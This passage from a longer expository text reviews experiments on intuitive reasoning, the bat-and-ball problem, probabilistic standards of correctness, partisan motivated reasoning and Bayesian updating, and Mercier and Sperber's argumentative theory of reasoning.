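De Neys argues that the correction view also has a logical problem. If only deliberation can produce the right answer, people can't notice that their intuition conflicts with that answer until they have deliberated. But noticing the conflict is supposed to be what makes them start deliberating.

He proposes that intuition can produce both answers. Hearing that a man at the event is strong makes people think he is a boxer, while the large number of technicians there makes them think he is a technician. If one intuition is much stronger, people go with it, but if the two are about equally strong, they feel unsure and stop to think.

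Many people who give the tempting wrong answer seem to sense that something is wrong. They tend to be slower and less confident than they are on easy versions of the same problem, even when a time limit or a memory task leaves little room for deliberation, though not every study has found this. Thompson and colleagues also found that people were more likely to reconsider an answer if it had not felt right at first.

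### The bat and the ball

The most famous of these problems comes from Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

In seven two-response studies of the bat-and-ball problem, reported in *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys found that few people solved it, but many of those who did gave the right answer immediately. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?* (2019), Raoelison and De Neys gave participants 50 standard and control versions in a row, and most were still making the same mistake at the end. A handful saw the solution after a few attempts, and from then on their quick answers were usually right too.

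An explanation works much better than practice. In *From bias to sound intuiting* (2021), Boissin, Caparos and colleagues gave 104 people the original problem, and 21% solved it. After reading a few sentences explaining why the ball couldn't cost 10 cents, 68% solved a new problem about a banana and an apple. After a second explanation, they had at most six and a half seconds to read and answer a problem about pens and pencils, and 54% of those who answered in time were right.

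Boissin and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments that used the full two-response design and gave the explanation to only some participants. Most of those who received it then got the answer right on the first, rushed attempt. The effect was still there two months later.

An argument therefore changed what came to mind before people had time to think. Fine had suggested that moral intuitions can begin this way, but moral psychologists seldom observe the earlier reasoning, whereas Boissin and colleagues observed both stages. By the end, a participant's correct answer came before any reason for it, as the order claim requires, but the cause claim did not hold because the explanation had produced the intuition.

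Some people, however, resist correction. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly about the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick divide people into four types. The reflective get the answer right. The careless get it wrong but can solve the problem once they hear that their answer is incorrect. The hopeless can't or won't solve it. The stubborn keep their answer even after hearing that it is wrong, and many people kept theirs even when simple arithmetic contradicted it. Most of those who gave the tempting answer were completely sure of it.

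The participants who stuck to their wrong answer are the best evidence in this research for the insensitivity claim, because they had nothing obvious to gain from it and the argument against it was short. But they may not have been rationalising. Meyer and Frederick point out that people often know they reached the wrong answer by subtracting $1 from $1.10. If they give that as their explanation, they are reporting the true cause of their mistake.

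### Criticisms and results from 2025 and 2026

Meyer and Frederick are not convinced that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. De Neys accepts that no time limit or memory task can guarantee that people haven't deliberated at all, so a critic can always say that the test should have been stricter. He replies that earlier researchers used the same methods to argue that deliberation was necessary, and that stricter conditions have usually not changed the results.

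Evans and others have also asked whether quick right answers show any grasp of logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) recounts that people respond to whether an argument is valid even when they are only rating how likeable or bright it is. But the problems in such studies are simple, and a superficial cue may point to the right answer. In 2022 Omid Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to judge only whether conclusions were believable. Valid arguments interfered with these judgements, but so did arguments of the form "If p then q; q; therefore p", which look valid but are not. People seem to have responded to the pattern of the sentences.

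New experiments continue to find that people can reach correct answers quickly. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (Beucler, 2025) used questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two and don't notice that it should be Noah. Those who noticed often did so without deliberating, and those who missed it were less confident than usual even when they answered in a hurry. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) used problems like the one about boxers and also concludes that people can pick up logical structure through fast thinking.

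Other researchers doubt that intuitive and deliberate thinking are so different. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, told 128 people to make decisions either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions greatly changed how long people took and how conscious the decision felt, yet a single model explained both kinds of decision. In this model, the options and evidence strengthen or weaken one another until they form a consistent whole, much as Simon and Read propose for beliefs. If the result holds for other tasks, a decision can feel more reasoned without being made differently.

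In a 2025 preprint, *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, De Neys argues that psychologists have asked too little about what deliberation is for. He lists four functions, including generating answers and justifying them. The dispute between the correction and justification views is then about how often people do each, which may depend on the circumstances. People correct more of their errors when they receive feedback or have a motive to be accurate, according to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA-JTF3*, a plan for an experiment to test this across cultures. Bago and De Neys paid most of their participants 50 cents or less and did not tell them when they were wrong.

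### Which answers count as errors

All these accuracy rates depend on a standard of correctness. Wason's generation used textbook logic, in which people take the premises as certain and ask what must follow. Since the 1990s many psychologists have preferred probability theory, because most everyday reasoning starts from things people only partly believe. On this approach, good reasoning means having degrees of belief that are consistent with one another and revising them sensibly when new evidence arrives.

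Textbook logic and the probabilistic approach treat the word "if" differently. In a set of ten cards, one pairs an A with a 3, one pairs an A with a 7, and eight have no A. Textbook logic counts "if a card has an A, it has a 3" as true of the A-3 card and of every card without an A, so the probability that it is true of a card drawn at random is 9 in 10. On the probabilistic approach, the probability of "if p then q" is P(q | p), the probability of q given p. Only the two cards with an A matter, so the answer is 1 in 2. Over and Evans report that most people's judgements agree with the probabilistic answer, so judgements that textbook logic counts as mistakes are correct on the probabilistic approach.

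Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the popular choice in the selection task can be reasonable too. Suppose you want to know whether eating a certain mushroom always makes people ill. In a town of 1,000 people, 10 ate it and 20 are ill. If the mushroom always causes illness, half of the ill people ate it. If it is harmless, only about 1% of them did. Asking an ill person whether they ate it, which is like turning over the 3, therefore tells you a lot. Asking a well person, which is like turning over the 7, tells you little, because they will almost certainly say no whether the mushroom is harmful or not.

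Wason's claim was only about four cards, so A and 7 was still the right answer to his question. But people who chose the A and the 3 may have been using a method that works well in daily life. That would justify their choice of cards but not their explanations, since Wason and Evans's participants gave opposite reasons for choosing the same two cards.

The approach is also kinder to belief bias. If a valid argument leads to something incredible, it is sensible to doubt the premises. Probability theory limits how much doubt is allowed:

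1 − P(conclusion) ≤ the sum of 1 − P(premise) over all the premises.

If someone thinks there is only a 10% chance that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, their doubts about the two premises must therefore add up to at least 90 percentage points. The first premise is easy to doubt that much because it is false, since carrots are both cheap and nutritional. It is then rational to reject the conclusion. The only mistake is to say that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, and people who say this may be answering the more useful question of whether to believe it.

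The argument "If she has measles, she has a rash; she has a rash; therefore she has measles" is invalid, but a rash is still evidence of measles. The rarer rashes are in people without measles, the stronger that evidence is.

Other errors are still errors under probability theory. Over and Evans imagine a group of 100 people that includes two medical experts. Both experts would say that a certain drug works, and so would half of the other 98 people. If someone says that the drug works, the chance that this person is an expert is 2 in 51, or about 4%. When problems like this are stated as probabilities, people tend to give much higher answers, the same mistake they made about the engineers and lawyers. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that many more people get such problems right when the numbers are counts of people. The problems about boxers and technicians also have the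 same correct answers under both standards, so their two-response results would still hold under probability theory. Some of the "wrong" answers about arguments, however, might not be wrong.

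## Experiments on how partisans weigh evidence

People usually care more about their political opinions than about whether vitamin tablets are nutritional. They campaign for those opinions, vote on them and choose friends partly by them, so politics is a good place to look for motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Someone who accepts every study that suits her party and finds a flaw in every study that doesn't may be inventing the flaws to protect a view that no evidence would change.

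### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, carried out the best-known experiment of this kind. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain the students' ratings of the studies.

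For each study, students read a card with the result, then a fuller account with data, criticisms and a reply to the critics. They rated how convincing the study was from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the averages:

| Average rating of how convincing | Students for the death penalty | Students against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
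| Study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

This pattern, in which people find evidence stronger when it agrees with what they already think, is called biased assimilation. Lord and colleagues also asked students how their opinions had changed after reading the two studies, which pointed in opposite directions. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The researchers concluded that mixed evidence moves opposing opinions further apart.

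The students reported much less of this after reading the result cards alone. At that stage supporters said they had moved 0.6 points further in favour and opponents 0.5 points further against. Both groups said they had moved towards whatever each card reported, but further when the result suited them. Opponents who read that the death penalty deters murder said they had moved 0.4 points in its favour. After reading the fuller account of the same study, they said they had moved 0.9 points against it. The extra material to reason about seems to have given them more to object to.

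In 2014 Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found the same pattern in the ratings and in the reported changes. They still think the conclusion about polarisation was wrong, partly because the students reported their own change of opinion, and a person asked how her view has changed may simply describe how strongly she holds it. Later researchers, including Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), also measured opinions before and after the reading, and according to Guess and Coppock no replication has found polarisation with this measure. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call real polarisation infrequent and point out that some of the apparent cases are people who had no opinion and formed a moderate one.

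The other reason is that all 48 students read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. People with extreme views moved in the same directions, although their response to the favourable studies was too small to distinguish from chance.

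People can criticise a study and still learn from it. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment in which Ziva Kunda gave people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than other people did, but they also became considerably more worried about getting the disease. A researcher who looked only at their criticisms would have thought the evidence had not affected them.

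In Guess and Coppock's experiment, support for the death penalty changed less than belief in deterrence. This is reasonable for anyone who supports executions mainly as just punishment. But if someone says she supports them because they save lives, and her support is just as strong after she stops believing that, then it does not depend on the reason she gave. The cause claim would be true of her. The experiment did not collect people's reasons, so it can't show how many supporters are like this.

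### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether people give up a belief when the evidence for it is discredited. Students read two case histories of firefighters, which suggested either that risk-takers make better firefighters or the opposite. The researchers then told most of the students that the cases were fictitious. These students still tended to believe in whichever link they had read about, an effect called belief perseverance.

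Only the insensitivity claim is true of this belief, as with the reader who still trusts a medicine after the researchers have withdrawn the trial. The students had nothing at stake in the selection of firefighters, so they are unlikely to have kept the belief because they wanted it to be true.

Anderson and colleagues thought the students' own explanations helped to sustain the belief. These explanations should have added little to the students' confidence, because people can readily explain either result. Someone who reads that risk-takers do well may think that a firefighter has to enter a burning building without hesitating, but someone who reads the opposite cases could just as easily think that a cautious firefighter avoids a collapsing roof. Either thought is still plausible after the cases are discredited, so keeping some of the belief may seem sensible. Wason and Evans's participants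 also trusted their explanations too much, finding convincing reasons for whichever cards they heard were correct.

### Bayes' rule and two readers of one study

To decide whether a response to evidence is biased, we need a standard for an unbiased one. Bayes' rule provides it. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false).

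The last part, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1, such as the clever arguer's verdict about the diamond, leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose Nina thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and Paul thinks there is a 20% chance. They read a study that found deterrence. Before seeing the result, both think there is a 50% chance that the study's methods are sound. They also agree that a sound study would find deterrence 90% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't, while an unsound study would find it 50% of the time either way. The probability of this result is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if deterrence exists, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it doesn't, so the likelihood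 ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3.

Nina's odds rise from 4 to about 9.3, a probability of 90%. Paul's rise from 0.25 to about 0.58, or 37%. Both have moved in the direction the evidence supports, and their odds have risen by the same factor.

Their opinions of the study, however, now differ. Nina expected a sound study to find deterrence 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, compared with 50% for an unsound one. Since it did find deterrence, she should now be 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%, confident in its methods. Paul expected a sound study to find deterrence only 26% of the time, so his confidence in the methods should fall to 34%. They disagree even though they read the same study, trusted it equally at the start, and reasoned without error or wishful thinking.

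If they then read an equally good study that found no deterrence, they should return to 80% and 20%. But Nina should be 55% confident in the methods of the study that agreed with her and 26% confident in those of the other, and Paul's figures should be the reverse. Two consistent people would therefore produce the ratings that Lord and colleagues found, without their beliefs polarising.

Consistent people can also polarise if they trust different researchers beforehand. Suppose Nina has complete confidence in the team that found deterrence and considers the other team's work no more informative than a coin toss, while Paul thinks the reverse. The two studies then multiply Nina's odds by 9 and divide Paul's by 9, which moves her to 97% and him to 3%. Both might have good grounds for their trust, such as past experience of each team's work.

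### Why a wish can look like a prior

Someone who badly wants the death penalty to work might also rate the favourable study highly and the unfavourable one poorly. But she would adjust the likelihood ratio to get the answer she wants, whereas Nina worked it out from her beliefs about studies and crime. We can't tell from the ratings alone which kind of reader gave them.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the problem of observational equivalence. They imagine someone who doubts climate change, rejects a scientific report on it and accepts an article calling it a hoax. He may be protecting his opinion, or he may honestly trust the journalist more than the scientists. The difference matters for persuasion because an honest doubter needs a source he finds credible, while a better source will do little for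 someone protecting his opinion.

Druckman and McGrath apply the same reasoning to an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded every group except well-informed Republicans. These Republicans might have used their knowledge to reject an unwelcome message, or they might already have distrusted climate scientists. People who follow politics closely have had more chance to pick up that distrust from their party's leaders. Druckman and McGrath think most of the evidence on climate opinions fits either explanation, but they do not conclude that motivated reasoning is rare.

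Many experimenters try to get round the problem by reversing a piece of information so that it flatters one side or the other. In a 2013 study, the legal scholar Dan Kahan told participants that a reasoning test, similar to the bat-and-ball problem, measured open-mindedness. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid when it favoured those who accept climate change, and people on the right thought it more valid when it favoured sceptics. But Tappin and colleagues point out that reversing the information also changes how well it fits people's existing beliefs. Anyone who already thinks that climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test that finds them open-minded.

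Some motivated beliefs may be impossible to detect with tests of this kind. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that a person's wishes could affect only her prior belief. She would then respond to new evidence exactly as an impartial person with the same prior would, so an experiment that measures her response would not detect the bias. They add that this kind of bias is less harmful, because people with different wishes would still eventually agree given enough evidence.

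### Skin cream and gun control

According to Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, political disagreements last because people process information in ways that protect the beliefs their group expects them to have. One voter's opinion about climate change makes no difference to the climate, but she could lose her friends' respect if she disagrees with them. She may therefore be better off sharing their belief, whether or not it is true.

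Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested the theory on people with different levels of numeracy, the ability and willingness to use numbers. Some participants had to say what these invented results implied about a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

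The largest number is the count of patients who used the cream and improved, so the cream seems to work. People who take a shortcut compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and reach the same conclusion. But the groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between proportions. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 out of 298 (74.8%) improved, compared with 107 out of 128 (83.6%) of those who did not, so patients were more likely to improve without it. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two headings swapped, so that the cream worked but a quick look suggested that it didn't.

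For the political version, the researchers used the same four numbers as counts of cities with and without gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives one form of the problem, in which crime rose in 223 of the cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in the other cities it rose in 107 and fell in 21. At a glance, gun control seems to increase crime. But crime rose in 74.8% of the cities that had it and 83.6% of those that didn't, so the data favour gun control. When the headings are swapped, gun control seems at a glance to reduce crime, but the correct comparison counts against it.

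People with higher numeracy did better on the skin-cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun-control problem, liberal Democrats tended to get the answer right when the data favoured gun control, and conservative Republicans tended to get it right when the data counted against gun control. The gap between the two parties was widest among the most numerate.

Kahan's explanation is that numerate people put in the effort only when the first impression is unwelcome. A liberal who sees 223 cities with rising crime works out the percentages and finds that gun control did better. A conservative likes the first impression and stops there. When the headings are swapped, the conservative works out the percentages and the liberal stops. People with poor numeracy can't work out the percentages in either case, so their politics affects their answers less. Evans and his colleagues had similarly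 suggested that people seem to check arguments more carefully when the conclusions are unbelievable.

If this is right, skill in reasoning makes people more partisan. The most educated members of each party would also be the least likely to agree with the other side, and teaching people statistics would not help them settle political disputes. That would strongly support the rationaliser picture. However, the liberal who finds the right answer has worked it out from the numbers, so the cause claim is false of her conclusion, and the bias is in her decision to check the numbers.

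### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

The first attempts to replicate Kahan's result mostly succeeded. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues knew of four replications, one of them by Kahan himself. In their own experiment, 746 people, most of them British, judged from data whether a strict entry policy for immigrants reduced or increased radicalisation. Politics affected the answers, with egalitarian participants less likely to be right when the data showed that the strict policy worked. But the gap between political camps was no wider among more numerate participants.

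Their experiment had fewer participants than the 1,600 they had planned for, and all of them first spent ten minutes researching the topic online, which might have changed how they approached the table. Only 43% answered correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. The table was misleading enough that even people with above-average numeracy got it right only 46% of the time.

By 2023 the evidence had shifted against the finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted ten independent teams that had tried to replicate it. One, in Australia, had succeeded, six had failed and three had mixed results. The mixed results included a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021). The failures included *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), in which Democrats and Republicans among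 1,114 participants read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns almost equally well.

Kahan had argued that the failures might be due to small samples of unrepresentative volunteers. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the US population, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. They used the original numbers and divided the participants among five topics, including gun control, taxation and illegal immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

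The result for gun control was, if anything, the reverse of the original. The right answer's political slant made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the others. This contrast between the groups could have been due to chance, but it does not support the view that numerate people are the most biased.

Guessing might explain some of the 9.3-point effect of political identity. Many participants probably could not interpret the table, and people who guess tend to pick the answer they already think is true. Stagnaro and colleagues checked this by asking people about their prior beliefs. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched those beliefs, but accounting for the beliefs only reduced the effect of political identity to 8.1 points. So partisanship had an effect beyond people's beliefs on the topic, at least to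 the extent that the questions captured those beliefs.

### Judging a study before seeing its results

Scientists can stop results from influencing judgements of method by hiding the results. Celniker (2022) tested this in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. In his first study, 466 people read about research on the death penalty that compared ten pairs of neighbouring states. Half of them rated the methods before learning the results, judging, for example, whether ten pairs were enough and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime. The other half answered the same questions after learning that the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs.

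Among people who did not know the results, ratings of the methods were unrelated to opinion of the death penalty. Among those who did, each extra point of support on a seven-point scale raised the rating by 0.26 points, so the strongest supporter would rate the same methods about 1.6 points higher than the strongest opponent. The difference came mostly from people who disliked the results. Opponents who saw the results rated the methods 0.93 points lower than opponents who had not, while supporters who saw them gave ratings only 0.16 points higher than other supporters, which could be chance. A second study, on whether trigger warnings reduce anxiety, found a similar but smaller bias.

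This experiment tests in groups the pattern shown by the manager's spelling mistake in the first section. Opponents who knew the study's results thought its sample was inadequate, while opponents who didn't know the results thought better of the same sample. The sample's inadequacy therefore can't fully explain why the first group rejected the study, and at least some of their criticisms must have come after the rejection. Both the order claim and the cause claim are true of those criticisms.

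It is harder to say whether the critics were being unreasonable. Nina and Paul also changed their opinion of a study's methods when they saw the result, and so did the reader who doubted that ice cream prolongs life. Jonathan Baron and John Jost have defended ratings of this kind on similar grounds. Celniker replies that a surprising result is not evidence about whether the murder rate is a good measure of violent crime. That is a good answer for his most specific questions, but participants seem not to have treated them as specific. Those who gave a low rating on one question tended to give low ratings on the others, as if they had judged the study as a whole and applied that judgement to each feature. Nisbett and Wilson's students did this when they came to dislike a cold teacher and then disliked his accent.

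Celniker tried to separate wishes from beliefs by asking people whether they supported the policy and whether they thought it worked. In the death-penalty study, belief that the policy worked had its own effect, and the separate effect of support fell just short of significance. In the trigger-warning study, only support had a separate effect. *Of preferences and priors*, a later paper on the same four studies (4,010 participants in total), concludes that preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently. But most of their influence overlapped. A single question is also a rough measure of what people believe, and their support for the policy may reflect some of the belief that the question missed. The separate effect of support is therefore good evidence that wishes matter, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that beliefs alone explain the bias.

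Opponents of the death penalty who rated the methods first later found the unwelcome results more credible, by 0.40 points. But across the studies, people who rated the methods first usually changed their opinions no more than the others did. As with Kunda's coffee drinkers, the bias was clearer in what people said about the evidence than in what they came to believe.

### Designs in which the right response is known

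Another way to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs is to use evidence of known strength. Tappin and colleagues showed about 500 Americans 16 political claims from fact-checking websites and asked for the probability that each was true. After each answer, a computer displayed the word TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew would be right two times in three. Later they gave their probabilities again. The likelihood ratio is 2 for TRUE and one half for FALSE, so someone who starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5, and sees TRUE should move to odds of 3, which is 75%.

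People who did well on reasoning problems like the bat and the ball were closer to the right answer overall than low scorers, and close to the Bayesian answer both for signals that favoured their party and for signals that didn't. Low scorers overreacted to unfavourable signals and underreacted to favourable ones. This largely explains why high scorers made more use of favourable signals and less use of unfavourable ones than low scorers did, a pattern that looked like the bias Kahan had described. The experiment counts against the idea that clever people are the most biased, though each signal was a single word from a computer, which gave participants little to argue with.

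The economist Michael Thaler (2024) devised a subtler test, which Little and Nunnari consider particularly sharp. He asked people factual questions on political topics and had each give a median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them the true answer was higher or lower than their median, and they judged whether the source was reliable.

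Suppose a Democrat gives her median guess for the number of murders under a Republican president, and a source says that the true number is higher. She thinks the number is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so a source that always tells the truth would say "higher" with probability ½, and so would a source that always lies. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change her trust in the source. The same is true of a Republican who hears "higher". If the two change their trust differently, their prior beliefs about murder can't explain it, because the message is relative to each person's own median guess.

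People nevertheless trusted the source more when its message was politically welcome. This is the clearest evidence that what people want to be true can affect how they weigh evidence, though this conclusion depends on people reporting their medians accurately. A Democrat who privately suspects that the number is higher than the median she reported would be right to put a little more trust in a message that it is higher.

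### Changing the order of the evidence

Both of these designs give people unnaturally simple evidence. Little and Nunnari wanted to use real political information, and they found a way to do it using a property of Bayes' rule. To update on two pieces of evidence, you multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. If the order changes people's final opinions, they aren't following the rule.

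The researchers recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed each of them six recent proposals from state ballots. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people a list on which their own party was in favour and others a list on which it was opposed. Participants also read an argument for or against the proposal, either before or after they saw the list. If a wish to agree with their party distorts how people read an argument, the list should have more influence when it comes first, because the wish can't affect their reading until they know where the party stands.

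The list raised people's stated chance of voting for a proposal by about 12 percentage points when their own party was in favour. The argument had less than half that effect. People also found arguments more persuasive when they already agreed with them. In many earlier studies, researchers took findings like these as signs of motivated reasoning. But seeing the list first made no difference. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the one motivated reasoning predicts, and the data ruled out an increase of even one point. Participants seem to have treated their party's view as information about whether a proposal was good, which is reasonable for people who generally agree with their party.

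A second experiment, also with 1,500 people, used an assigned side in place of party. Each participant had to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus if it was persuasive, and read four pieces of information about it. Some learned their side before reading the information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued in favour were 7 points more likely to support the proposal than people who argued against. Among those who learned it beforehand, the gap was nearly 12 points.

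The 7 points probably come from self-persuasion, which Vaidis and colleagues' students may also have experienced when they wrote in favour of higher fees. The extra 4.7 points must have come from the reading. People who knew which side they were on moved towards it as they read, and they made more use of the information that suited it. They were only slightly more likely to remember that information later, and the difference could have been due to chance.

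The participants were behaving a little like the clever arguer with the two boxes, but they had no political stake in the side they argued for. Someone who has to write a case in favour will look for useful material, and what she collects may sway her even if she has no wish to believe it. The same may have happened to Engel and Glöckner's prosecutors and defence lawyers, who read the same evidence differently. Either way, people who are preparing to argue weigh evidence less fairly than people who are making up their minds.

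The proposals were not highly partisan, since politicians from both parties were on each side. On abortion or gun control, loyalty might affect how people read an argument even if it did not do so here. Little and Nunnari chose neutral topics because people would already know their party's position on partisan ones, which would make the order of the information meaningless. The test also assumes that people don't reinterpret an argument when they learn their party's position. Anyone who does would reach the same biased opinion in either order, and the experiment would not detect the bias.

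### How large the motivated part is

Stagnaro and colleagues provide the best estimate for partisan topics. After allowing for prior beliefs, they found that partisanship changed the proportion of correct answers by about 8 percentage points. In the simplest case, this means 8 people in 100 get the answer right or wrong depending on whether it suits their side, and the other 92 give the same answer either way. Some of those 92 may be too confused by the table for their politics to affect their answers. The estimate for neutral topics, from Little and Nunnari's first experiment, is close to zero.

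These figures describe how people interpret evidence. People's comments on evidence are more biased than their interpretations, and the findings about comments are also more secure. Ratings collected 35 years later closely matched those that Lord and colleagues collected in the 1970s, and Celniker's four preregistered studies all showed that knowing the results changed people's opinion of the methods. It is less certain how much of this bias comes from what people wish were true. Thaler's result and the separate effect of support in Celniker's studies both suggest that wishes play some part, but prior beliefs could account for much of the rest. The claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased has the weakest support, since the largest and most representative test found no sign of it.

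None of these experiments supports the strong form of the insensitivity claim. When researchers measured beliefs before and after people saw evidence, and compared people who had seen different evidence, people on both sides shifted their beliefs towards the evidence they had seen, including those who had criticised it.

However, the experimenters chose what participants read. In ordinary life, people decide what to read and when to stop looking, so a partisan who weighs everything she reads fairly could still end up badly misinformed if she reads only one side. Most participants were also ordinary citizens judging a question for a few minutes. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists, who spend their working lives arguing for a side, may be most prone to motivated reasoning.

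## Experiments on whether arguments change minds

Little and Nunnari found that people read evidence less fairly once they knew which side they had to argue for. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would expect this, because they think human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. They accept much of the view that reasoning is rationalisation, but they also predict that good arguments from someone else will change people's minds. Researchers have tested that prediction with logic puzzles, news reports, philosophy classes and conversations with chatbots.

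### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber's theory, set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), starts from a problem of trust. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lying. Listeners who believed everything would be easy to deceive, but if they believed only people they trusted, they would miss a lot of useful information. Arguments help because listeners can judge them for themselves. Someone who can follow a mathematical proof will find it as convincing from a dishonest person as from an honest one.

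On this theory, people should behave differently when they produce arguments and when they judge them. Producers should show myside bias, giving mostly arguments for their own side, because arguments for the other side would not help them persuade anyone. They should also be lazy. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), imagines a couple choosing between two flats. Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn and says that his commute would be shorter. Sarah replies that hers would be longer, and he points out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared that answer, but she might have raised many other objections, so it was less work to wait for hers.

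Listeners, by contrast, should be demanding, so that weak arguments don't mislead them. They should also be objective enough to accept a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike, since otherwise they would gain nothing from listening.

The theory therefore agrees with the order and cause claims about the reasons people produce. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), Mercier and Sperber write that the reasons participants give for their answers in experiments probably played no part in producing them, and that this is generally true of the reasons people give. But the theory contradicts the insensitivity claim, because it implies that people will give up a judgement when someone else gives them a good enough reason.

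Good group performance is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, points out that the main rival view, that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions, doesn't predict that groups will reason badly. That view has more trouble explaining why people reason so poorly alone.

Mercier and Sperber also say what would count against their theory, such as evidence that people are deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views. Another example is evidence that myside bias occurs throughout the mind and not just in reasoning, because the bias would then need no special explanation. Oeberst and Imhoff come close to claiming that it does occur throughout the mind when they trace many biases to a general habit of processing information in ways that fit existing beliefs.

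### People who rejected their own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) adapted the choice-blindness trick to compare how people treat the same argument when they produce it and when they judge it. The researchers gave 237 Americans five short logic problems online and asked them to explain each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other things, none of the apples are organic, and participants had to decide what they could say for certain about the shop's fruit. The right answer is that some of it is not organic, but it is tempting to say that none of it is.

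Participants then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their minds. On one problem, the computer showed participants an answer they had not given as though it were theirs, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
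|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Of the rest, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| – when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| – when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

In the second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. On one problem, 141 people kept their quick answer and 23 changed it. They changed 17% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so writing an argument did little to help people notice a mistake. A few minutes later, the researchers showed people their own argument on that problem as if it were a stranger's. Among those who did not notice, many rejected the argument, and correct answers rose from 43% to 64%.

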